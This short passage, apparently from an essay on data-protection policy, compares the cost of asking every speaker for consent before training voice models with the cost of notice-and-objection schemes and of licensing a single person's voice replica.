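The cost of asking for consent depends on how many people must be asked. If it cost €5 to contact each speaker and record the answer, a developer would spend €500,000 on a collection of 100,000 voices, more than a university laboratory could afford. For general training, giving people notice and a right to object, as in the Cologne case, would cost much less where the law allows that approach. A company that wants to sell a replica of Ruth has to ask only her, so the cost of asking is small.
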